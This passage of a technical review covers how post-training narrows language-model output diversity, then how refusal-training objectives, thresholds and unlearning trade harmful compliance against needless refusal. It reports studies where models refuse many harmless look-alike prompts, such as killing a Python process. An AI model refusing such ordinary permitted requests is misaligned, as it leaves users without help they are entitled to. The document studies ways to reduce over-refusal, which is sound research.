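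*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) applied the lexical, semantic and logical measures to summaries of Reddit posts by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with 16 summaries sampled for each of 500 posts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the summaries of a given post much less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. On some measures, summaries of different posts also became more alike. However, the model trained with reinforcement learning coped better with unfamiliar inputs. On instruction following, the study found no meaningful difference in diversity between the two methods.

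Some of the lost variety may consist of mistakes. To separate mistakes from valid alternatives, it helps to have a count of how many different answers a model effectively gives. If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$, two independent answers match with probability

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$$

and $1/C(p)$ is the effective number of answers. For four equally likely answers, it is 4. Here is an invented example with 16 attempts at a maths problem:

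| Attempts | Effective number, all attempts | Effective number, right attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 4 right by algebra, 4 right by geometry, 8 different mistakes | 6.4 | 2 |
| Trained model X: 8 right by algebra, 8 right by geometry | 2 | 2 |
| Trained model Y: 16 right by algebra | 1 | 1 |

Model X has lost most of its variety but no useful methods. Model Y has also lost a valid method, geometry, which matters if the next problem can't be solved any other way.

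### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, creative writing and contested moral questions. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and removed any reasoning text before measuring diversity.

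The checkpoints belong to three lines that share a base model. The Think line started with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same three stages with more varied data, including responses from several GPT models. The RL-Zero line used only reinforcement learning, applied directly to the base model. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

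| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

After post-training, the models lost diversity in meaning more than in wording. On creative writing, the Think line's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of distinct stories, by a measure that also accounts for partial similarity, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think line lost the most diversity on tasks about contested values (78%) and common misconceptions (79%).

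Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers less diverse. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tasks, but diversity stayed about the same almost everywhere, though stories became slightly more varied. Training had therefore changed the distribution of answers itself, so skipping the reasoning didn't restore the lost diversity.

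#### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all responses and among only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among correct responses, the model has lost valid alternatives.

| Task | Share of the diversity loss that remained among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
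| Mathematics (three datasets) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval was wrong code, but most of the variety lost on format instructions was valid responses. For stories or moral questions, researchers can't separate valid from invalid losses without first deciding which responses count as acceptable.

When a model loses correct alternatives, a developer gains less from majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of that difference is a ceiling effect, since the Think model already got 93% right on a single attempt. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off, which both scored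 about 49% on algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

RL-Zero's 93% retention is weak evidence for skipping supervised fine-tuning, because these models had also improved much less, and training that hardly changes a model's behaviour will usually preserve its diversity. The RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

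#### What a preference loss could have changed

The largest drop in diversity in the table came from ordinary cross-entropy on narrow data, before any preference training, so replacing DPO with IPO or a capped loss couldn't have prevented it. DPO accounted for only 4 points of the diversity lost in the Think line but 23 in the Instruct line, where a different preference loss could have preserved more.

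The Instruct line is evidence against blaming the drop in diversity at this stage on cross-entropy's lack of a finite optimum on consistent labels. Its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised that to 62% using the same loss on broader data. A finite target wouldn't supply the missing variety either. If 97% of the training stories share a plot, cross-entropy has a finite optimum that gives that plot a probability of 0.97. Label smoothing would reserve some probability for other tokens, but would spread it over the whole vocabulary rather than over other good stories.

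The study is observational, though. Nobody trained the same checkpoint on narrow and broad data with everything else fixed, and all the models come from one family. Data also explain how each line lost diversity better than how much it lost, since both ended with about a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that preserving more diversity will take changes to the algorithm, and suggest removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero. Removing it can't be enough on its own, because the reinforcement learning in the Think line had no KL penalty either.

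*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) also found the main collapse at supervised fine-tuning, in two other open model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. The models were prompted for random choices, such as a digit or a die roll, with 100 different lead-ins. The base models' preferred numbers depended heavily on the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, every lead-in produced nearly the same distribution, and DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated it further on the already common numbers.

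Samanta and colleagues argue that fine-tuning selects a "seed" distribution that already exists in the base model. They picked the seed afterwards as the closest match among 100 candidates, so the evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the collapse, which doesn't depend on that choice.

### Fine-tuning can also correct diversity

If training on narrow data reduces a model's diversity, training on representative data should be able to restore it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tests this using the collision ratio $C(q)/C(p)$, where $C(q)$ is the model's matching probability and $C(p)$ is that of the population it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model's effective number of answers is half the population's. A ratio below 1 means the model is over-dispersed, so its answers are more varied than the population's.

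Training on a finite sample can cause either error. Let $b$ be the difference between the average prediction over many training runs and the true distribution $p$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

where the variance is how much the predicted probabilities vary from run to run. Suppose the population is split evenly between two answers, and half the training runs give 0.9 to one answer while the other half give 0.9 to the other. The average prediction is exactly right, yet every single model has a matching probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5. That gap comes entirely from the variance. The last term can be negative and outweigh the other two. If 90% of people give one answer and the model still predicts 50-50, its matching probability is 0.5 instead of 0.82, and it is too varied.

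#### The theorem and its conditions

Skobelev and colleagues then proved that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The KL divergence here is the model's cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. The proof compares the two distributions over pairs of answers. Their matching probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between pairs. The divergence for a pair is twice that for a single answer, so the matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. The same bound holds if partial similarity replaces exact matching.

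For example, suppose people choose evenly among four plots, so $C(p)=0.25$. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's matching probability must lie between 0.15 and 0.35, so its effective number of plots is between 2.9 and 6.7.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any given fine-tuning run will get that close. It also measures closeness to the distribution that produced the training data, which may not be the one a developer wants. A model that perfectly imitates two repetitive teachers will be as repetitive as they are, so the Olmo results don't contradict the theorem. The bound is also weak for long responses, because small errors at each token add up. An excess of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives a divergence of 2, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

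#### Surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. But training on small datasets could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to that level, rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

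On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1, measured by similarity in program structure.

These models had already been through post-training, so plain cross-entropy on representative data can reverse a collapse, at least for short answers. But a correct collision ratio doesn't guarantee correct content, because a model that reverses a 70-30 split of opinion still has the right probability that two answers match. Skobelev and colleagues also limit their claim to errors from finite samples. If the optimum of a preference objective is itself too concentrated, more preference data won't help.

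### One-sided data and steerability

A narrow default can be acceptable. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat when it knows nothing about the user, as long as it suggests a vegan recipe to a vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use "default collapse" for the narrowing of unprompted answers and "steerability" for the ability to adopt another view on request. They tested whether training that causes default collapse also damages steerability.

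One study trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism, so that they would always choose the same end. All three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) received supervised fine-tuning, and some also received DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became less able to answer from the opposite side when told to. With DPO and reinforcement learning, weaker regularisation towards the starting model made this loss of ability worse.

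The models had mostly stopped recognising which answer matched the opposite view, and outright refusals explained only a small share of the failures. After Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1 to identify which answer expressed which view, its steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and its default behaviour changed little. Part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording.

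Real preference data are rarely this one-sided, so the experiment shows a direction of change but not how much steerability commercial models have lost. The default had shifted early, and further training continued to reduce steerability after the models already answered as intended. A finite-target loss that stopped changing the models at that point might have avoided some of this reduction, but Dierking and colleagues didn't test one.

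### How much the preference objective matters

Preference training can reduce diversity even when a model is still diverse after supervised fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts. Its semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.32 after ORPO, which adds a logistic preference term to cross-entropy. Diversity therefore depended on the objective, but neither DPO nor ORPO has a finite target on consistent labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether a finite target would preserve more diversity.

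Data mattered at least as much in the same experiments. Supervised fine-tuning alone, on a mixture of Reddit posts and news articles, gave a diversity of 0.31, about the same as ORPO. When a larger teacher model wrote the preferred news summaries, diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 under the losses that train on fixed data. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of human ones. Reinforcement learning with the same synthetic preferences kept more diversity, at 0.22 to 0.25.

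Yang and Holtzman (2025) measured token-level diversity with a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and found that it falls after alignment training. If we convert the first-token entropies in *The Alignment Paradox* with $e^H$, the effective number of choices also falls, from about 38 in the Tülu 3 base model to about 7 in the final one. But comparing base and aligned models can't isolate the effect of the preference objective, and fewer token choices don't always mean fewer ideas. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token-level and output-level diversity differently.

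#### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the objective itself is at fault. They show that minority preferences can almost disappear even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and call this preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reference model says "apples" 80% of the time. With a KL strength of $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's odds are the product of these two odds, so it says "apples" about 90% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ raises this share further. Early stopping can reduce the effect, but training still moves the model towards the same skewed policy.

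Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+H(\pi)$$

The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so the odds of two responses are $e^{r_A-r_B}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these equal the raters' odds, so the model says "apples" 70% of the time. For real text, Xiao and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language, since most possible strings of tokens are gibberish. This lowered the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B. The mismatch shrank but did not disappear, and these figures measure agreement with a reward model, not with people.

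#### Separating entropy from the reference model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards entropy, and the other (cross-entropy with the reference model) penalises responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each part its own weight:

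$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives back the ordinary KL penalty. For two responses, the optimal odds are the reference odds to the power $\beta/\alpha$, multiplied by the raters' odds to the power $1/\alpha$. If 80% of raters prefer A and the reference model has no preference, the optimum is as follows:

| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Probability of A |
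|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

Slocum and colleagues also derived a version that trains directly on preference pairs. It uses the logistic loss

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

so on consistent labels its target is still unbounded. Where raters disagree, raising $\alpha$ to 1 moves the optimum to their actual split (if the reference model is neutral). The gain in diversity therefore comes from a more accurate optimum, not from a finite target. As with DPO, a single label per pair can still hide the disagreement.

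Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences. Soft preference learning produced more varied text than DPO, with less loss of quality than raising DPO's sampling temperature. Models trained with it also solved more hard maths problems over repeated attempts and were better calibrated on multiple-choice tests. The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in the preference data is noise, in which case copying the raters' split exactly would copy their mistakes too.

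Another approach changes the kind of KL divergence. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which DPO with the usual (reverse) KL had the best accuracy and the worst diversity, while forward KL had the opposite result. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalises a model for dropping any of them. However, Xiao and colleagues proved that changing the divergence doesn't remove the bias towards the reference model's preferences.

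#### A target for the mix of views

Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer set a target for how often each perspective should appear, and that training penalise departures from it. At the optimum, the odds between two perspectives are a weighted geometric average of the target odds and the odds that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce. If ordinary training would favour one view by 999 to 1 and the target is an even split, the favoured view still appears 97% of the time when the target has half the weight, and 67% of the time when it has nine-tenths. Within each perspective, the responses keep the same relative probabilities as before.

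Stance-distribution matching pools responses across many prompts and uses a judge model to rate the view each one expresses. In two preliminary tests, it moved the mix of views closer to the target while the model still learned to favour the rewarded side on another dimension. Because the method pools prompts, a model could meet the target and still give the same view every time it is asked a particular question.

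#### Does an infinite optimum force a collapse?

In theory, whether post-training reduces diversity among equally good responses depends on the training method. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, modelled how training changes the probabilities of different correct solutions. In their model, DPO pushes these probabilities towards equality, even though its loss has no finite target. They class this as a form of diversity decay because it ignores whether the solutions differ in substance, but equal probabilities have the highest entropy. GRPO keeps the solutions' starting ratios, apart from random drift. STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, makes the most common one dominate. A loss that pushes down wrong answers without limit can therefore still preserve a range of correct solutions.

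The concentration that GX-Chen and colleagues describe arises when rewards differ slightly or the reference model already favours one response. IPO should reduce the effect of a slight difference in preference, because its optimum is less extreme than DPO's at the same $\beta$. No published study seems to have tested this prediction by directly comparing the diversity of real text generated under DPO and IPO.

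A useful comparison would train a model with each loss, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and using the same preference pairs. It would tune $\beta$ separately for each loss, as Tang and colleagues did, and compare models of similar quality. Counting only acceptable responses would then show whether IPO preserved good alternatives or just more mistakes.

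## Finite targets in safety training

The main argument for an unbounded target in safety training is that one harmful answer can do great damage, so any remaining chance of one seems worth reducing. Few users will mind if a chat assistant writes a slightly worse story one time in fifty, but its developer has a serious problem if it answers one in fifty requests for help with a weapon. The argument for a finite target is that training without a limit can make a model refuse harmless requests. Also, if a model assigns a probability near 1 to every decision, a reviewer can't tell which ones were doubtful.

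### How wide a margin does refusal need?

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and let $m$ be the score of refusing minus the score of complying. The model complies with probability $1/(1+e^m)$. A developer who tolerates compliance with a share $\varepsilon$ of harmful requests therefore needs a margin of

$$m=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Margin | Chance of complying | Harmful answers per million harmful requests |
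|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 2.2% | 22,000 |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 9.2 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 13.8 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Huang, Li and colleagues tested a capped version of DPO, mainly with a ceiling of 3.8. If a developer used 3.8 as the target margin between refusing and complying, the model would comply with about one harmful request in 46. A margin of 13.8, which is still a finite target, would reduce that to one in a million.

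A finite target can even be the stricter choice in practice. By the earlier calculation, a margin starting from 0 would reach 3.8 at time 48 under the logistic loss, and 13.8 only at about time 985,000. Under a squared loss with a target of 13.8, it would be within 1% of the target by time 2.3. But such a loss also pushes very hard on mislabelled examples, so a few harmless requests marked as harmful could do a lot of damage.

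IPO's target is a change from the reference model's margin, so the final margin is the sum of the two. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5. If the reference model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, its margin starts at −2.2 and ends at 2.8, which leaves 5.7% compliance. Reducing compliance to one in a million from the same starting point takes a log-ratio margin of 16, or a $\beta$ of about 0.03. Real models can also comply in many wordings. If a thousand compliant answers each have a log-probability 13.8 below the refusal's, their combined probability is about 0.1%.

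The severity of harm also affects which requests a model should refuse, which is separate from how firmly it refuses them. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is harmful. If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is the better choice whenever $q$ exceeds 0.1%. Applying this rule requires a good estimate of $q$. Widening the margins on requests that the model already classifies correctly does not improve that estimate.

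### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

The simplest refusal training adds harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the supervised fine-tuning data. Cross-entropy then keeps raising the probability of refusing. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

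Lu and colleagues explain this by measuring how similarly a change in the weights affects the model's outputs on two prompts. If the effects are similar, training the model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the other. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes were highly similar by this measure from the start of fine-tuning to the end.

A simple calculation shows how this interacts with the target. Suppose a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike both start with a refusal margin of −5, and each step moves the look-alike by a fixed fraction of the harmful prompt's movement. When the harmful prompt reaches its target, the model refuses the look-alike this often:

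| Target for the harmful prompt | Look-alike moves half as far | Look-alike moves a fifth as far |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 35% | 4% |
| 13.8 | 99% | 22% |

Harmless examples in the training data would lower all four figures. A stricter target causes more needless refusals in both columns, but the increase is much smaller when the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Lu and colleagues' method, DCR, teaches the model this distinction before refusal training. It pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and seemingly harmful prompts, pushing hardest on pairs that are still similar. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, DCR raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 71%, while safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. For LLaMA-3-8B, the share answered rose from 59% to 85% and safe responses fell from 93% to 91%, but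 accuracy on a science test dropped from 56% to 51%.

A cap on the margin might not have had the same effect. In ordinary refusal training, the smallest model's probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% during the early and middle stages. A cap acts only after a margin has grown large, so it would come too late to prevent refusals that spread to normal prompts early in training.

### Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts

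A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts, so researchers also need to report how often a model refuses harmless ones. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusal rates on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. When they fine-tuned five models on refusals alone, three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

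Mixing in helpful answers restored some selectivity. Zbib and colleagues then separately tried adding DPO and an inference guard, a safety check that runs when the model is in use. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmless prompts, then on harmful ones.

| Model | Before | Mixed fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Fine-tuning with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | 16.9% / 89.2% |
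| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.0% / 90.0% | – | 22.0% / 93.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | 18.5% / 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | 14.8% / 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | 11.6% / 86.9% |

DPO made Llama refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, but made the other three models refuse less often. Its training pairs favoured refusals on harmful prompts and helpful answers on harmless ones, so the unbounded loss encouraged both refusing and answering. An unbounded target therefore doesn't guarantee stricter refusal. The guard, Llama Guard 3, also raised some rates and lowered others, and it doesn't officially support Arabic.

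Zbib and colleagues conclude that a developer should choose a target for each model and keep only the additions that help meet it. Their own target was to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. Raising it to 95% increased refusals of harmless prompts by 7.8 to 23.4 points, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

These rates are far above one in a million, although not every missed refusal is dangerous. Of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, human reviewers judged 25 harmful. The test is also too small to confirm a very low rate. Even with no failures on 1,254 prompts, a developer could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.24%. Confirming a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million prompts without a failure.

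Wide margins on the training prompts don't guarantee that a model will refuse unfamiliar harmful prompts. The training refusals were all in standard Arabic, and when Zbib and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on harmful prompts in Arabic written in Latin letters, refusal rates ranged from 35% to 89%. Adding more varied training examples seems more promising than widening the margins on the existing ones.

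### Replacing DPO with IPO

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an unbounded and a finite-target preference loss. Two models are trained together. The first rewrites harmful and harmless requests so that the second will mistake one kind for the other, and the second learns to respond correctly. The preference data come from a judge model that compares pairs of responses. The main method uses DPO's logistic loss, and a variant uses IPO's squared loss.

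| Model and measure | Original | DPO version | IPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers to plain requests | 11.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers to rewritten requests | 69.6% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless requests answered | 100% | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers to plain requests | 15.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers to rewritten requests | 58.6% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
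| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 69.9% | 78.8% |

On Qwen, the two losses performed about equally well. On Llama, the IPO version answered more harmless requests but also gave more harmful answers to plain requests. One would expect this trade-off from a looser target, but it appeared only on Llama. Both losses also used the same $\beta$ of 0.1, although Tang and colleagues found that the best value differs between losses.

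It's also unclear how large the IPO target was. The paper first gives the usual loss, whose target for the log-ratio margin is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The version it derives for this method also multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$, which makes the target $1/(2\beta^2)$, or 50. If the code followed the second formula, the comparison is little evidence about moderate targets, because DPO's gradient is already close to zero at a margin of 50.

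Other choices mattered much more than the loss. The DPO version normally trains on responses generated with a running average of the model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, Qwen's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scored each response separately raised the rate to 30.8%.

### Targets for internal activations

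Training can also set targets for a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such targets to reduce needless refusals. They computed a refusal direction $R$ by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They first tried training the model to shift every prompt's activation by the same amount along $R$, but it then produced nonsense.

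Their method, ACTOR, makes the shift depend on the prompt. If $a$ is the current activation and $\text{Proj}_R(a)$ is the part of it that lies along $R$, the target is

$$a_{\text{target}}=a\mp\alpha\,\text{Proj}_R(a)$$

with a minus sign for harmless prompts and a plus sign for harmful ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Training then adjusts a single layer so that its activation points in the target's direction.

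The table gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that each model answered, averaged over five test sets, and the share of harmful prompts that it refused.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered, before → after | Harmful prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% → 90.7% | 99.6% → 99.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.5% → 84.1% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 71.8% → 77.0% | 94.0% → 92.5% |

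Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the first figure for Llama-2-7B to 81.3%, with the same refusal rate on harmful prompts as ACTOR. The gain is large and the drop in refusals is small, but the share of harmful prompts that Llama-2-7B didn't refuse rose from 0.38% to 0.97%, about two and a half times its earlier level.

ACTOR's targets are finite at each step, but they don't set a final endpoint. The method recomputes them from the current activations before every update, so when the activations reach one target, the next is further on. Repeated rounds of IPO have a similar effect when the reference model is updated. In practice, a low learning rate and three passes over the data limit the total change.

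The shifts are also only roughly "just enough". For refused harmless prompts, Dabas and colleagues searched for the smallest shift that changed the refusal into an answer. Its size correlated with the length of the projection at 0.63, so the projection accounts for only about 40% of the variation. Their simplified theory assumes that the model refuses when $R\cdot a$ exceeds a threshold $d$. The smallest shift that produces an answer would then stop at the threshold, like a one-sided cap. Removing a fixed fraction of the projection, as ACTOR does, moves some prompts too far and others not far enough.

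### Thresholds set after training

Another option is to set the model's strictness after training. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adds a special token to the start of every training response, one kind for refusals and another for answers. The trained model predicts this token first, then writes the matching kind of response. The developer can make the model refuse whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds a threshold $T$, and can lower $T$ to get more refusals without retraining.

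They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse several kinds of requests, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones. The training data also contained similar requests that the model should answer. Before they adjusted the threshold $T$, adding the tokens reduced wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3% and raised refusal rates in all five categories. Setting $T=0.1$ then increased correct refusals but also raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%.

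Separate tokens for each category gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for only two categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could use this to be strict about weapons and lenient about vague questions. Tokens don't fully determine the response. The model still refused in 46 of the 323 responses that followed an answer token.

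Moving the threshold $T$ changes very little if training has pushed nearly every token probability to 0 or 1, as GRPO did with the self-judgements in *Know When You're Wrong*. This is a good reason to keep margins moderate during training and apply strictness afterwards through the threshold. But a cost ratio that calls for a threshold of 0.001 needs far better calibration than the refusal token had. Its ECE was 0.12, and 0.11 after temperature scaling.

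*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check to a finished model. It scores each prompt with fixed rules or a simple classifier on the model's activations, and intervenes only when a clear score conflicts with the model's first response. It has one threshold for allowing answers and another for enforcing refusals. Chang and colleagues choose both for each model by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to limit how often a chosen kind of error occurs. The guarantee holds only if new prompts resemble the held-out ones, and with $n$ examples the lowest error rate it can cover is $1/(n+1)$. A limit of one in a million would therefore need about a million harmful examples.

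### Limits on a safety cost

Developers can also put the tolerated failure rate into the training objective. Chang and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. It trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, then maximises helpfulness subject to a safety constraint. In general form, such an objective is

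$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the safety cost and $d$ the limit. The usual way to solve it is to maximise $r-\lambda c$ and adjust the weight $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it while the cost is below. Once the model is safely under the limit, safety stops competing with helpfulness. This works like a one-sided cap on the whole policy, unlike a cap on the reward of each response.

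The constraint applies to an average, so it can allow harm to be concentrated in one kind of request. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1, any other answer has a cost of 0, and $d=0.01$, the model can meet the limit by complying with 1% of each kind of request in the training mix, or with every request of one kind that makes up 1% of the mix. A developer who considers some harms much worse than others would need to assign them higher costs or set a separate limit for each. The limit also gives little protection if the cost model misses harmful answers.

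### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model, so that the model can't help much even if it fails to refuse. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 four-option questions as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%, and a good unlearning method brings a model close to that level while preserving its score on general tests such as MMLU.

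The oldest of three common losses is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by minimising $\ln\pi(y)$ for a text $y$ that the model should forget. This loss has no lower bound, since $\ln\pi(y)$ goes to minus infinity as $\pi(y)$ goes to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model can therefore keep moving away from its starting point at a constant speed, even after it has forgotten the text. In their experiments, the model's general abilities soon collapsed and it wrote gibberish.

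Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response left out:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss can't fall below zero, but it reaches zero only when the text's probability does. It therefore has a floor but no finite target. The push on the text's log-probability compares as follows at $\beta=0.1$:

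| Fall in log-probability so far | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 |

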